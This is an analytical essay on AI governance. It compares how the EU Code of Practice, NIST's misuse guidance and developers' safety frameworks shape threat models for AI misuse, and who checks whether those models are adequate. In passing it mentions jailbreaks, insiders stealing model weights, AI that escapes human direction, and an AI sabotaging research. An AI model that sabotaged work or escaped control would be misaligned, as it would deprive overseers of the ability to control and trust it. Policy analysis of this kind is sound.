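The usual objection to the ceiling argument is that a minimum list doesn't have to be exhaustive. The Code already combines the two approaches by requiring signatories to assess four named risks, including cyber offence, and to look for others. Defenders of open terms can answer that a minimum still draws money and attention to the listed items. This is true, but a developer with no list can do even less, such as naming three gangs and calling that appropriate.

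When the Code came out in July 2025, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, criticised the duty to search for unlisted risks because companies would have to look continually for potentially conceivable ones. But without this duty, companies could treat the four listed risks as the only ones they had to consider. A company that opposes long lists because they are incomplete can't consistently oppose searching for what they leave out, although it can reasonably ask how far it has to search.

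### An open standard can demand more over time

A duty to use the state of the art requires better methods as they become available, without anyone having to amend the text. If the Code had instead named the best method of 2025 for building attack scenarios, a signatory could have kept using it after researchers published a better one.

Three of the Code's recitals support leaving its terms open. Recital (f), on innovation, encourages developers to advance the state of the art, and a more efficient method counts as an advance if the developer can demonstrate equal or better results. Recital (g), on precaution, matters most where poor data prevents a complete assessment. It calls for developers to consider how quickly models are spreading and improving when they identify risks. Recital (i) links interpreting the chapter by its purpose to the speed of AI development, so that the chapter stays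 effective as models change.

Suppose a developer's model can't yet attack a hospital unaided, but each of its last three models came much closer than the one before. Under recital (g), the developer should consider where that trend leads before deciding that no such risk exists. It would also struggle, under recital (i), to argue that a method that was adequate for the first model must still be adequate for the fourth.

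But an open standard can also weaken. The Code defines best practice by what developers accept, so if they all came to accept that interviews with police investigators add nothing, best practice would no longer include them. A developer that wants to spend less might use Recital (f) to present a cheap set of machine-written scenarios as an efficient innovation. It would have to demonstrate that the results were as good, but somebody would have to check that demonstration. Since recitals create no duties, whether the standard rises depends largely on how the AI Office uses them.

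There is little evidence yet about whether the EU's Code of Practice and similar rules make companies' practices safer. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published two days after the final text, predicted that the Code would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to assess in detail how the European and Californian requirements will affect risk management or actual harm.

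### What NIST changed between its two drafts

After the first round of comments, NIST made some parts of its guidance more specific and left others more open.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 | Developer's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the objectives | The practices are examples of how organisations can meet them | Organisations can meet them "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate" | Wider |
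| Contents of a threat profile | Capabilities, actor and malicious tasks | Actor, whole chain of tasks, the model's relevance to each task, and harm | Narrower |
| Coverage of the list | The "significant ways" in which attackers might misuse the model | Profiles based on the capabilities the developer anticipates | Wider |
| Records of expert advice on the list | Who the experts were and what they contributed | No such record suggested | Wider |
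| Limit on risk | A threshold for each threat profile, in writing | Risk considered "in the context of organizational risk tolerances" | Wider |
| Particular dangers | No separate appendix | Long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse | Narrower |

NIST's first draft already described its practices as non-exhaustive and allowed alternatives, so developers had plenty of discretion before the words "they deem" were added.

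The loss of the written thresholds probably matters more. Under the first draft, a developer that followed the advice would have recorded, for example, that it would not accept more than a 1 per cent chance per year of a major hospital attack. If it later released the model despite estimating the risk at 3 per cent, anyone who saw both documents could have spotted the conflict. The developer would still have chosen the 1 per cent limit itself, and could have raised it, since the first draft allowed higher limits as expected benefits grew. Under the second draft, a developer can follow the advice without writing down a number.

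One set of comments on the first draft shows that the same people can want both detail and flexibility. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) wrote *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* as researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford. They found NIST's definition of the models it covers too unclear. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the definition's technical criteria on size and training, though they thought few if any of these posed serious risks.

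They suggested settling the easy cases with examples, such as including any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and excluding models that handle only images. For the rest, they wanted NIST to "leave some ambiguity", because nobody was certain which models were dangerous. This is a sensible way to treat a vague term. A developer of a small image generator would know that it could ignore the guidance, and NIST would not have to invent a precise boundary it couldn't justify.

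On most other subjects they asked for more. They wanted advice on how to estimate risk, heavier duties for developers of the most capable models and lighter ones for others, and direct reports to the government on certain matters. They also recommended that, before releasing the most capable models, developers prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

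NIST's second draft meets some of these requests. It allows implementation to vary with a developer's size and resources, whereas the GovAI researchers wanted it to depend on the risks and benefits of the developer's models as well. They had also advised against basing release decisions on whether estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and asked for capability thresholds instead. The second draft drops the risk threshold, and its new Practice 2.1 comes close to a capability threshold by matching expected capabilities to safeguards. But the practice doesn't include setting in advance the level of capability at which each safeguard becomes necessary.

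### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* makes the most developed argument for starting with open terms. It uses "principle" for roughly what lawyers call a standard, and treats principles and rules as two ends of a scale. It recommends choosing a point on the scale for each requirement separately, since a regulator may be ready to specify what a report must contain but not how a safeguard must be designed.

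The limit on how specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. The next question is whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should supply the detail, which depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose interests fit the aim, and who can supervise whom.

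Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to preventing misuse and conclude that requirements should stay quite abstract. They think standards bodies should set objectives, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), and leave the techniques to developers.

Threat models themselves may allow more detail than this. One of the paper's tests for understanding a risk is being able to explain the chain of events that leads to harm. Police, insurers and victims have seen many ransomware attacks from beginning to end, whereas hardly anyone has seen a criminal group make a new biological weapon. By that test, officials could already be fairly specific about the steps and actors in a ransomware profile while leaving the biological one more open.

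The authors recommend that governments start with high-level principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up their own expertise. As best practices emerge and regulators become more capable, the approach should probably become more rule-based. Their argument rests on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
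- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

If someone contests one or more of these assumptions, the authors accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better. The fourth is unusual in a case for flexibility, and it explains why they insist on close oversight. They suggest regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices.

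This argument therefore gives little support to NIST's draft, which offers open principles without oversight, whereas the Code at least has the AI Office to oversee it. A developer that cites *From Principles to Rules* to justify deciding for itself what is appropriate is ignoring the paper's recommendation that open principles be paired with oversight.

The history of nuclear power complicates this case, because American regulation of it developed in the opposite order to the one proposed for AI. Regulators began with specific rules for reactors and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that the military had developed nuclear technology first, so regulators initially knew more than the industry, which is not true of AI. Their explanation is reasonable, but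 the example also shows that regulation doesn't naturally progress from principles to rules. Someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough to write specific rules. Schuett and colleagues give conditions for that decision but no date, and developers who prefer open terms have little reason to hurry it.

Their later work takes a similar position. In their comments to NIST, they asked for more detail where they thought it possible and for openness elsewhere. Anderljung then helped lead the drafting of the Code, as a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* notes, and it combines fixed reporting duties with open standards for most safety work, as he and his co-authors had recommended. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) cites their argument in proposing that the UK set requirements for companies without prescribing too closely how to meet them. Wills, at GovAI, argues in *The Case for Supervising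 Frontier AI Developers* that supervision might be the best way to manage the risks while allowing innovation. All of these proposals give someone other than the developer a role in applying the open terms.

### Why some companies object to rules and to vagueness

Industry groups often praise flexibility, but some also complain that vague duties leave companies unsure what the law requires. In *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the German industry federation BDI called the draft code's reporting burdens highly demanding and costly, but also said the draft failed to give adequate guidance on complying with the AI Act. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on a proposal to adjust the Act, BDI was still asking lawmakers to prioritize legal certainty.

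Uncertainty costs money even if the AI Office never objects. A cautious company that doesn't know how many hospital scenarios are enough may pay lawyers for advice, write thirty where three good ones would do, and postpone its release. A bolder competitor may write three poor ones and risk a dispute. Schuett and colleagues recognise that principles can lead some companies to comply too much and others too little, depending on their attitude to risk. This should worry people who care about safety as well as cost, because the careless company gets to market first.

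Schuett and colleagues think the leading developers can bear the uncertainty because there are only a handful of them and they are worth billions. This argument is less reassuring for a smaller company whose model barely passes the training threshold. But more rules wouldn't necessarily help that company, because checking compliance with a long list of technical requirements can be as expensive as interpreting a broad requirement.

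*Key Considerations on the third draft* objects to both specific requirements and vague ones. It asks the drafters to remove required qualifications for testing teams, such as a PhD, because in large companies researchers may design the tests while security engineers run them. It also argues that the duty to report "near-misses" (incidents that almost happened) is unclear in scope, and that compulsory outside assessment would create legal uncertainty.

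A company can consistently hold both views, because the most convenient text for it would state clearly what is enough to comply and still allow other ways of complying. Its view of a vague word will also depend on who interprets it. Developers interpret the terms in NIST's draft themselves, so vagueness does them no harm there, but the AI Office can disagree with a developer's reading of the Code, which makes the same word a legal risk.

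A less generous explanation is that some companies want fewer duties. Nearly every amendment in *Key Considerations* would remove a requirement, narrow it or make it optional. To address the unclear scope of "near-misses", it proposes making reporting them voluntary instead of defining the term. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* describes an open letter in which twelve digital associations also focused on the burden, calling the third draft an encouraging step but its reporting duties still too cumbersome.

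Officials could find out whether a company objects to the vagueness of the duty to report near-misses or to the reporting itself by proposing a definition. They might define a near-miss as any case in which a user got working attack code from a model despite its safeguards before the developer blocked the account. A company worried about uncertainty should welcome the clearer duty, even if it disputed the details. If it still wanted the duty removed, its objection would have been to the reporting.

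## The case that open terms permit narrow threat models

Some companies worry that vague duties create unnecessary work, but critics worry that the wording lets developers do too little. They can argue that the guidance lets developers choose among several threat models for the same AI model, and that developers will tend to choose a narrow one because it costs less and is less likely to delay a release. The developer can still claim to follow the guidance.

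It is hard to dispute that the guidance permits several threat models. In its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic favours flexibility. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety but does not specify the tests in detail. Even so, it acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

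A narrow threat model is also usually cheaper. Under NIST's draft, each threat profile adds testing and red-team work. A developer that leaves out intelligence services saves the cost of imitating them in tests and avoids a result that might delay the launch. The saving is smaller when one safeguard covers several profiles, since a filter that stops a gang from getting attack code will also hinder an intelligence service. A narrow list of profiles can also be expensive later if the developer has to withdraw the AI model.

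The developer's choice is final under NIST's draft, but the AI Office can object to a choice made under the Code. In both cases, the critics' conclusion holds only if cost and speed usually outweigh a developer's reasons for considering a wider range of threats. Whether that matters depends on how much a narrow threat model can change the result.

### One model, three results

Suppose a new model could help people make a biological weapon. Its developer will release it only if it adds at most 0.01 expected attacks a year, or one a century. The developer believes 1,000 novices and 20 trained biologists might try to make one. The model raises each novice's yearly chance of success from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, and each biologist's from 1 in a thousand to 3 in a thousand.

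To find the expected number of extra attacks, the developer multiplies the number of people by the increase in each person's chance. This gives 0.001 for the novices (1,000 × 0.000001) and 0.04 for the biologists (20 × 0.002).

In the scenario in the last row of the table, the biologists can already use a rival's AI tools, which give them a 2.8 in a thousand chance. The new model then raises their chance by only 0.2 in a thousand.

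| Threat model | Added by novices | Added by biologists | Total | Limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices only | 0.001 | Not counted | 0.001 | Passes |
| Both groups, without rival AI tools | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.041 | Fails |
| Both groups, with rival AI tools | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 | Passes |

Every figure could be an honest estimate. A developer that counted only novices could report that its model doubles their chance of success and still find the risk to be a tenth of its limit. The biologists add 40 times as much risk as the novices, although there are far fewer of them, because they were much closer to succeeding without the model.

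The result also depends on how many biologists the developer assumes. If the developer assumed 4 instead of 20, the total in the second row would fall to 0.009 and the model would pass. An official who suspected that 4 was too low would have trouble proving it, because nobody knows how many biologists want to build biological weapons.

A developer can narrow its threat model by limiting which actors it counts, as in this case, or by its choice of baseline for marginal risk. It can also count fewer kinds of harm, examine fewer steps in the attack, or assume that attackers have less access to the model.

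### The actors counted

NIST advises developers to consider how many attackers there may be and their motives, willingness and capacity. This advice should lead a developer to consider both groups in the example, but it doesn't require the developer to consider either.

Evidence about novices can make a threat model that covers only novices look more complete than it is. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. In the group with AI access, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

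These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. There is no sign in these results that the models helped novices finish, but with so few successes, a real difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected. We also can't infer from the trial what the same models would do for trained actors. A novice may fail by contaminating a sample, which advice on a screen does little to prevent, whereas a trained biologist seldom makes that mistake and may need help with a design problem instead. In the invented example, the total would fall only from 0.041 to 0.040 even if the model gave novices no help.

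Some developers consider skilled actors as well as novices. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* has separate biological and chemical scenarios for low-skilled and high-skilled groups. Anthropic has one threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds and another for well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

A trained chemist with little money fits neither of Anthropic's descriptions well. Safeguards against novices would probably hinder the chemist too, but a developer wouldn't know how much without testing them against someone with a chemist's skill.

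### The harms counted

NIST's draft explicitly covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent, but developers' frameworks mostly concentrate on catastrophes. In a 2025 letter to the European Commission, a group of organisations and researchers found that only one of the industry frameworks cited by the Code's chairs set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse content in a meaningful way. The letter was published as *Civil society's urgent warning* by the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation whose European office signed it.

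Meta considers a risk under its framework only if the outcome is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites similar features as reasons to give some risks special treatment. A model that helped criminals spread a new synthetic drug might fall outside Meta's framework even if thousands of people died, because the deaths would come gradually. Meta says it handles such harms through other safety processes.

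Persuasion is a harder case because developers doubt that they can measure it. Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. OpenAI's published framework under the Code lists no tiers for harmful manipulation. Both companies may be right that a threshold would be premature. But uncertainty about a harm is also a reason to study it, and a developer is under less pressure to fund that research when the result can't delay a release.

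Accidents raise a similar problem. A student might ask a model for a laboratory protocol, follow it in good faith and release a toxic gas. NIST excludes accidental harm from its guidelines, although its appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests that organisations may also consider it. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for more prominent advice on accidents because it expects well-intentioned people to cause a significant share of the harm, which a developer that lists only malicious actors would miss.

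There are good reasons to keep a catastrophe framework short. Meta (2025) argued in the February 2025 version of its framework that focusing on outcomes lets it concentrate on the most urgent dangers and avoid spreading its efforts across theoretical ones. Anthropic also has a usage policy that prohibits fraud and misinformation. However, a harm that appears only in a usage policy has less influence on a release, because the policy doesn't set a level of capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or hold back a model.

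A developer may also broaden its list over time. Meta's 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and Version 2 adds loss of control over AI. But that addition mostly concerns AI that escapes human direction rather than people who misuse it.

### The steps examined

Meta's 2025 framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If it would, and Meta couldn't reduce the risk, the company would stop developing the model. A model that gave "significant uplift" without enabling the whole scenario belonged in a lower tier, and Meta would hold it back until safeguards had reduced the risk. Meta didn't want to overstate a model's danger merely because it had a particular ability, or to hold back harmless models that could do a lot of good.

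The company's cyber scenario required "complete end to end automation" of an attack on a fully patched corporate network. Few gangs need that much help. Suppose an attack has four stages and a gang succeeds at each stage half the time, so it completes one attack in 16. If a model makes one stage certain to succeed, the gang completes one in eight, which is twice as many, even though people still carry out three of the four stages.

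The requirement that the target be well protected also excluded many targets. A hospital with old, unpatched computers would not have qualified, although it is easier to attack and patients could die. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the cyber threshold as very high.

Meta's reasoning about steps had a more basic weakness. Meta tested whether a model could uniquely enable an essential step on the route to a catastrophe. If it couldn't, Meta concluded that nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe, because they would still be unable to complete that step. This holds only for attackers who can't complete the step alone, and not for a trained biologist who can already grow a virus and only needs help making it spread.

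Meta's process also checked alarming results more thoroughly than reassuring ones. If a model appeared to enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers that might still prevent the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios and assess the model again. This check is sensible, and the pause is a real sacrifice, but a reassuring result did not prompt a similar search for easier routes that the scenario had missed.

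Version 2 corrects much of this. Its main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and the first cyber scenario now covers targets with security typical of their kind, which should include the hospital. "Uniquely enable" remains one of two routes to the Critical tier. Meta also changed the response at that tier from "Stop development" in the 2025 table to "Develop with Mitigations", which lets work continue if the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

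A developer can also miss steps that involve other software. Specialised biological AI models can help design more dangerous viruses, but non-experts find them difficult to use. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants NIST to put more emphasis on testing whether a general model can help someone operate these specialised models. A chatbot that provides no new information about viruses might still add a lot of risk by explaining how to run the specialist tool. A developer that tests only the chatbot's answers about viruses will miss that risk.

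### The access assumed

NIST recommends that red teams consider each level of access an attacker might have, from sending requests over the internet to holding a copy of the model's parameters. The level a developer assumes can decide whether a model passes. Suppose safeguards cut the benefit of the model in the invented example by nine-tenths for everyone. The total falls from 0.041 to 0.0041, and the model passes comfortably, provided nobody gets a copy without the safeguards.

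Developers recognise that publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download creates a problem. Anthropic observed in 2025 that such a model might be unable to pass its red-team tests, because users could probably remove the safeguards easily by training it further. Meta says it will update its report on a model if the model moves from a closed release to an open one.

Theft is harder to deal with because the developer has to decide which thieves to plan for. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed that decision for its ASL-3 security standard, which it required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have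 standing access to the systems that process the model's parameters or can ask for temporary access.

Anthropic made the change in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The timing gives critics a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show why the company made the change.

Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It therefore reasoned that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the model made little difference to the risk. The policy also applied the standard to models that could automate AI research, but there the company worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

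This reasoning is fairly persuasive if the attackers are numerous novices, who would find it much easier to copy a jailbreak from a website than to obtain a stolen model. It is weaker if they are a few trained people. An employee who secretly sold the model to the 20 biologists would give them all the help that the safeguards were supposed to block, and the risk they add would return to 0.04. A developer's choice of actors therefore affects which kinds of access it considers, because protection against insiders looks less necessary once it has decided that novices are the main danger.

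Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" on the web page that records the policy's history. That is fair if the exclusion was small, for example if only 20 engineers could request the access, but not if 2,000 employees could. The definition does not say how many people could.

The 2026 policy addresses insiders at a higher level of capability, when AI could replace or greatly accelerate large teams of leading researchers. At that level, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against malicious insiders with the fullest access, including the chief executive. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following them alone.

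### The baseline for marginal risk

Comparing a model with the tools attackers already have, as NIST advises, is the right way to predict what a release will change. If a rival's model already gives the biologists nearly everything they need, withholding a slightly better one would prevent few attacks and would deny its benefits to everyone else.

But the baseline rises with every release. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises the biologists' yearly chance of success by 0.4 in a thousand compared with the tools available at the time. Each developer adds 0.008 expected attacks, which is within the limit of 0.01, but together they add 0.08, which is eight times the limit.

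Whether a model passes also depends on the order of release. In the invented example, if two companies have the same model, the first to release it adds 0.041 expected attacks a year and fails, while the second adds none because attackers already have an equally good tool. Each company can therefore consider its own model safe if it expects the other to release first. The public is no safer, because the expected total after the release is 0.062 attacks a year whether or not the rival's tools existed beforehand.

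Meta's 2025 framework could be read to exclude harms that another AI model had already made possible. It counted an outcome as "net new" only if nobody could already bring it about at the same scale and cost, or with the same kind of attacker, using "existing tools and resources", which could include other AI models. Version 2 compares the outcome with what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI", so rival models no longer make Meta's look safer.

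Anthropic's 2025 policy used two baselines. To decide whether a model had crossed the threshold for weapons of mass destruction, the company compared it with the online resources of 2023, to see how much risk the current generation of models was creating. To decide whether the safeguards on a model that had crossed it were good enough, the company asked whether attackers could get help that greatly increased their abilities "relative to other available tools". Under this wording, a rival's release could make strong safeguards easier to approve, although it couldn't change whether a model needed them.

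A fixed baseline can't show how much difference a single release makes, and by 2030 a 2023 baseline may be out of date. Anthropic also admits that the comparison is hard to make in practice, but its July 2026 policy still refers to the best AI models of 2023 in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models at acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company paused while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore keeps its own plans separate from its more ambitious recommendations for the industry.

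The argument describes a real collective action problem, but any developer can use it, including one that only wants to release its model sooner. An outsider would have to judge whether the developer's caution would make things worse, and the developer would supply much of the evidence.

### Whether other incentives keep threat models broad

Developers also have reasons to choose broad threat models. A company that overlooks an obvious attack may have to pay its victims. This incentive is strongest for harms of moderate size. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion in damage, so its owners lose nothing from the last $450 billion. The prospect of lawsuits may also discourage a company from investigating risks, as Ramakrishnan warns.

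Reputational pressure works best when the public can see what a company has left out of its threat model. Customers might desert a developer whose model helped shut down a hospital, if somebody traced the attack to the model. Before an attack, outsiders can criticise only what the developer publishes. Both versions of Meta's framework describe its threat scenarios, but Meta withholds the full list of steps within them while it works out how to balance transparency with security. This caution is reasonable, because a detailed account could help an attacker, but it also means that critics can't easily tell whether a step is missing.

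Sincere concern has clearly influenced some decisions. In 2025, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat model carrying substantial risk, which is more than NIST asks of any developer. It also said it would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it found this increasingly difficult to establish without subjective judgments, so it published a report on sabotage risk.

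Written commitments can strengthen that concern. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the policy's 2026 rewrite, says the policy pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. This is the company's assessment of itself, but it is plausible because a team that has to meet a published standard can ask for the staff and time to do it.

Anthropic also shows how a developer that writes its own rules can loosen them when they become inconvenient, even if its reasons are good. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work. That may well be true, and hurried tests can miss dangerous abilities. The review also concluded that the policy needed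 more flexibility.

Meta adopted a broader test and a stricter baseline, while Anthropic narrowed its list of thieves, so these documents don't show a steady drift towards narrow threat models. A few published frameworks can't establish how developers in general behave, and threat models that a company never wrote down can't be examined. The critics' claim that developers *can* choose narrow threat models is therefore much better supported than their claim that developers *will tend* to, which is reasonable but has little direct evidence. The possibility alone may matter to the public, because one developer with a narrow threat model could release a dangerous model even if all its competitors were careful.

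### "An optional risk selection process"

Civil-society groups made a related complaint about the third draft of the EU's Code. The draft made some risks compulsory to assess and listed others in an appendix for "potential consideration", including risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. In CDT's letter, the groups objected that this turned risk assessment from a process of investigation and discovery into "an optional risk selection process by model providers".

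CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains that developers had to consider the additional risks if they were reasonably foreseeable, but would select one for full assessment only if it was specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. CDT thought this would exclude harms that come mainly from how widely a model is used. For example, an advanced model may be no more biased than a weaker one, but its biased answers can harm far more people if companies build thousands of products on it.

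The choice also limited later checks. CDT points out that outside assessors had to examine the risks the developer had identified but did not have to look for any it had left out.

The letter's phrase was too broad even for the third draft, since developers couldn't opt out of the compulsory list, and it is even less accurate for the final Code. Signatories must assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They must also search for other systemic risks, and the definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights. A signatory that never considered intimate images would not have done that search properly.

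Part of the complaint still applies. For any risk outside the four, the developer first decides whether it is systemic, and the definition requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models' capabilities. A developer could point out that much weaker models can also produce intimate images and conclude that it needn't consider the risk further. The AI Office could challenge that conclusion, but it would have to argue about what "specific" means before it could discuss the harm.

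Signatories must now assess the four compulsory risks, but they can choose the scenarios within each one. A signatory has to assess biological weapons, but the Code doesn't specify whether its scenarios must include the 20 trained biologists, an employee who steals the model, or a comparison with the tools of 2023. In the invented example, the developer could assess the compulsory risk, count only novices, and report a result of 0.001.

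## Who judges whether a threat model is adequate

The developer that counted only novices in its biological threat model stayed well within its own risk limit. It would have exceeded that limit if it had also counted trained biologists. Whether anyone catches and corrects the omission depends on who reads the threat model, what they have to check, and whether they can overrule the developer.

A reviewer may check adherence (whether the developer did what its documents promised) or adequacy (whether those documents were good enough). The developer in the example would pass an adherence check because it promised to assess novices and did. Only a reviewer checking adequacy has a reason to bring up the biologists.

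### A record that nobody has to read

Under Practice 1.2 of NIST's draft, this developer's file would contain its list of threat profiles, a plan for updating the list, and an account of how it judged the coverage adequate. In that account, the developer might explain that its specialists consider people with basic training the most likely misusers. The specialists could sincerely believe this, and the file would contain everything the practice suggests.

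NIST intends such records for "internal record-keeping or external information sharing", and the developer chooses which. Elsewhere the draft recommends regular public reports on misuse risks and how the developer assesses them, and suggests sharing threat profiles with other companies and the public. A biologist who read a list of actors that included only novices would probably notice the gap quickly.

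But the draft also advises developers to weigh openness against the danger of exposing sensitive information, and a cautious developer is especially likely to withhold its biological profiles. NIST mentions sharing sensitive details only with national security authorities as an option. Those officials might spot the gap too, but the developer doesn't have to show them anything.

The draft suggests that developers keep a summary, "for internal use", of possible deficiencies in their risk management. An employee could write in it that nobody had considered trained biologists, and the company could file the summary and still release the model.

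NIST says that third-party evaluators and auditors can review a developer's documentation, and it points them to several objectives, including the one on identifying misuse risk. Their review would therefore include the threat model itself, which is a broader role than the Code gives to outside evaluators. However, they can do this only if the developer shares the documentation.

### What the AI Office receives

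A signatory to the Code has to show its reasoning to an authority, the AI Office. It sends the Office its safety framework and then a Model Report for each model. The European Commission has developers submit both through a secure platform called EU SEND. The framework describes the developer's general approach, so most of the threat model appears in the Model Report, under Measures 7.2 and 7.3. The table shows what the developer in the example might write.

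| Measure | What the signatory provides | What this developer might write |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | Why the risk is acceptable, with the safety margin | We expect 0.001 attacks a year, a tenth of our limit |
| 7.2 | Foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail | Someone publishes a jailbreak that novices can copy |
| 7.3 | How it identified risks, and its assumptions about use | About 1,000 novices might try to make a weapon |
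| 7.3 | Results of its risk modelling, and its estimates with and without safeguards | The steps a person with basic training would take |
| 7.3 | All relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test | Novices' scores with and without the model |
| 10.1, on request | Its key decisions, and its reasons for any method it relies on as best practice or state of the art | Why we left out trained biologists |

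The developer could fill in the first five rows honestly and in detail without mentioning biologists, so an official would have to think of them independently. The Code does help, because an official who sees that the modelling covers one kind of attacker can ask about others. It also lets the AI Office request more samples from any test.

In the last row, the developer would have to explain the omission, but only if the Office asks. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions, although they don't have to collect them in one place until the Office asks. If the company's specialists discussed biologists and decided to leave them out, there should be some trace of the discussion, but there would be no decision to record if nobody thought of them.

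The Office may also receive the developer's conclusion before the threat model that supports it. A signatory normally provides the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but it may take up to 15 business days longer if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it sends an interim report, which must include the justification under Measure 7.2 but need not include the modelling and test results under Measure 7.3. For up to three weeks, while people were already using the model, officials could know that the developer had found the risk acceptable but be unable to see that its threat model counted only novices.

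Under Measure 1.3, signatories must also assess their own frameworks at least once a year after a release, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework no longer works. Samwald and colleagues divide this assessment into adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the signatory asks whether its processes are appropriate for the risks of its models, now and over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists any occasions when it departed from the framework and why, and makes a plan if this could happen again.

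The Code usefully makes developers consider whether their framework is adequate, since they could otherwise check each year only that they had followed it, even if it was poor. But the people who left out the biologists may also carry out the assessment. Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office receives the framework and its updates, but the measure doesn't mention the assessment, so the Office might have to request it. A developer that judged its framework adequate and changed nothing would have no update to send.

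### What outside evaluators check

The Code requires outside involvement mainly in testing the model. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. Signatories are exempt from using external evaluators if the model qualifies as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that second case, they must justify the lack of external evaluators in the Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

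The exception for a failed search is most likely to matter in biology. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and suitable arrangements for protecting information. Presumably few people know how terrorists might grow a virus and have also tested language models. The developer decides whether an applicant is qualified, so a strict reading of "significant domain expertise" could leave nobody to appoint. The AI Office could object if the developer had turned down several well-known specialists.

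Independence is also partly a matter of judgement. Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A laboratory that gets 60 per cent of its income from one developer clearly depends on it, and a university that receives a small fee for one test clearly doesn't. A firm that gets 15 per cent of its income from a developer and hopes for another contract next year is borderline.

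Even a fully independent evaluator may miss flaws in the threat model. Under Appendix 3, testers have to match the attackers in the developer's own scenarios. If those attackers are all novices, the evaluator might recruit 50 students, run a careful experiment, and correctly report that the model helps them very little. The AI Office would then receive an accurate report that doesn't cover more skilled attackers. The appendix does not call for the evaluator to review the scenarios or identify missing attackers.

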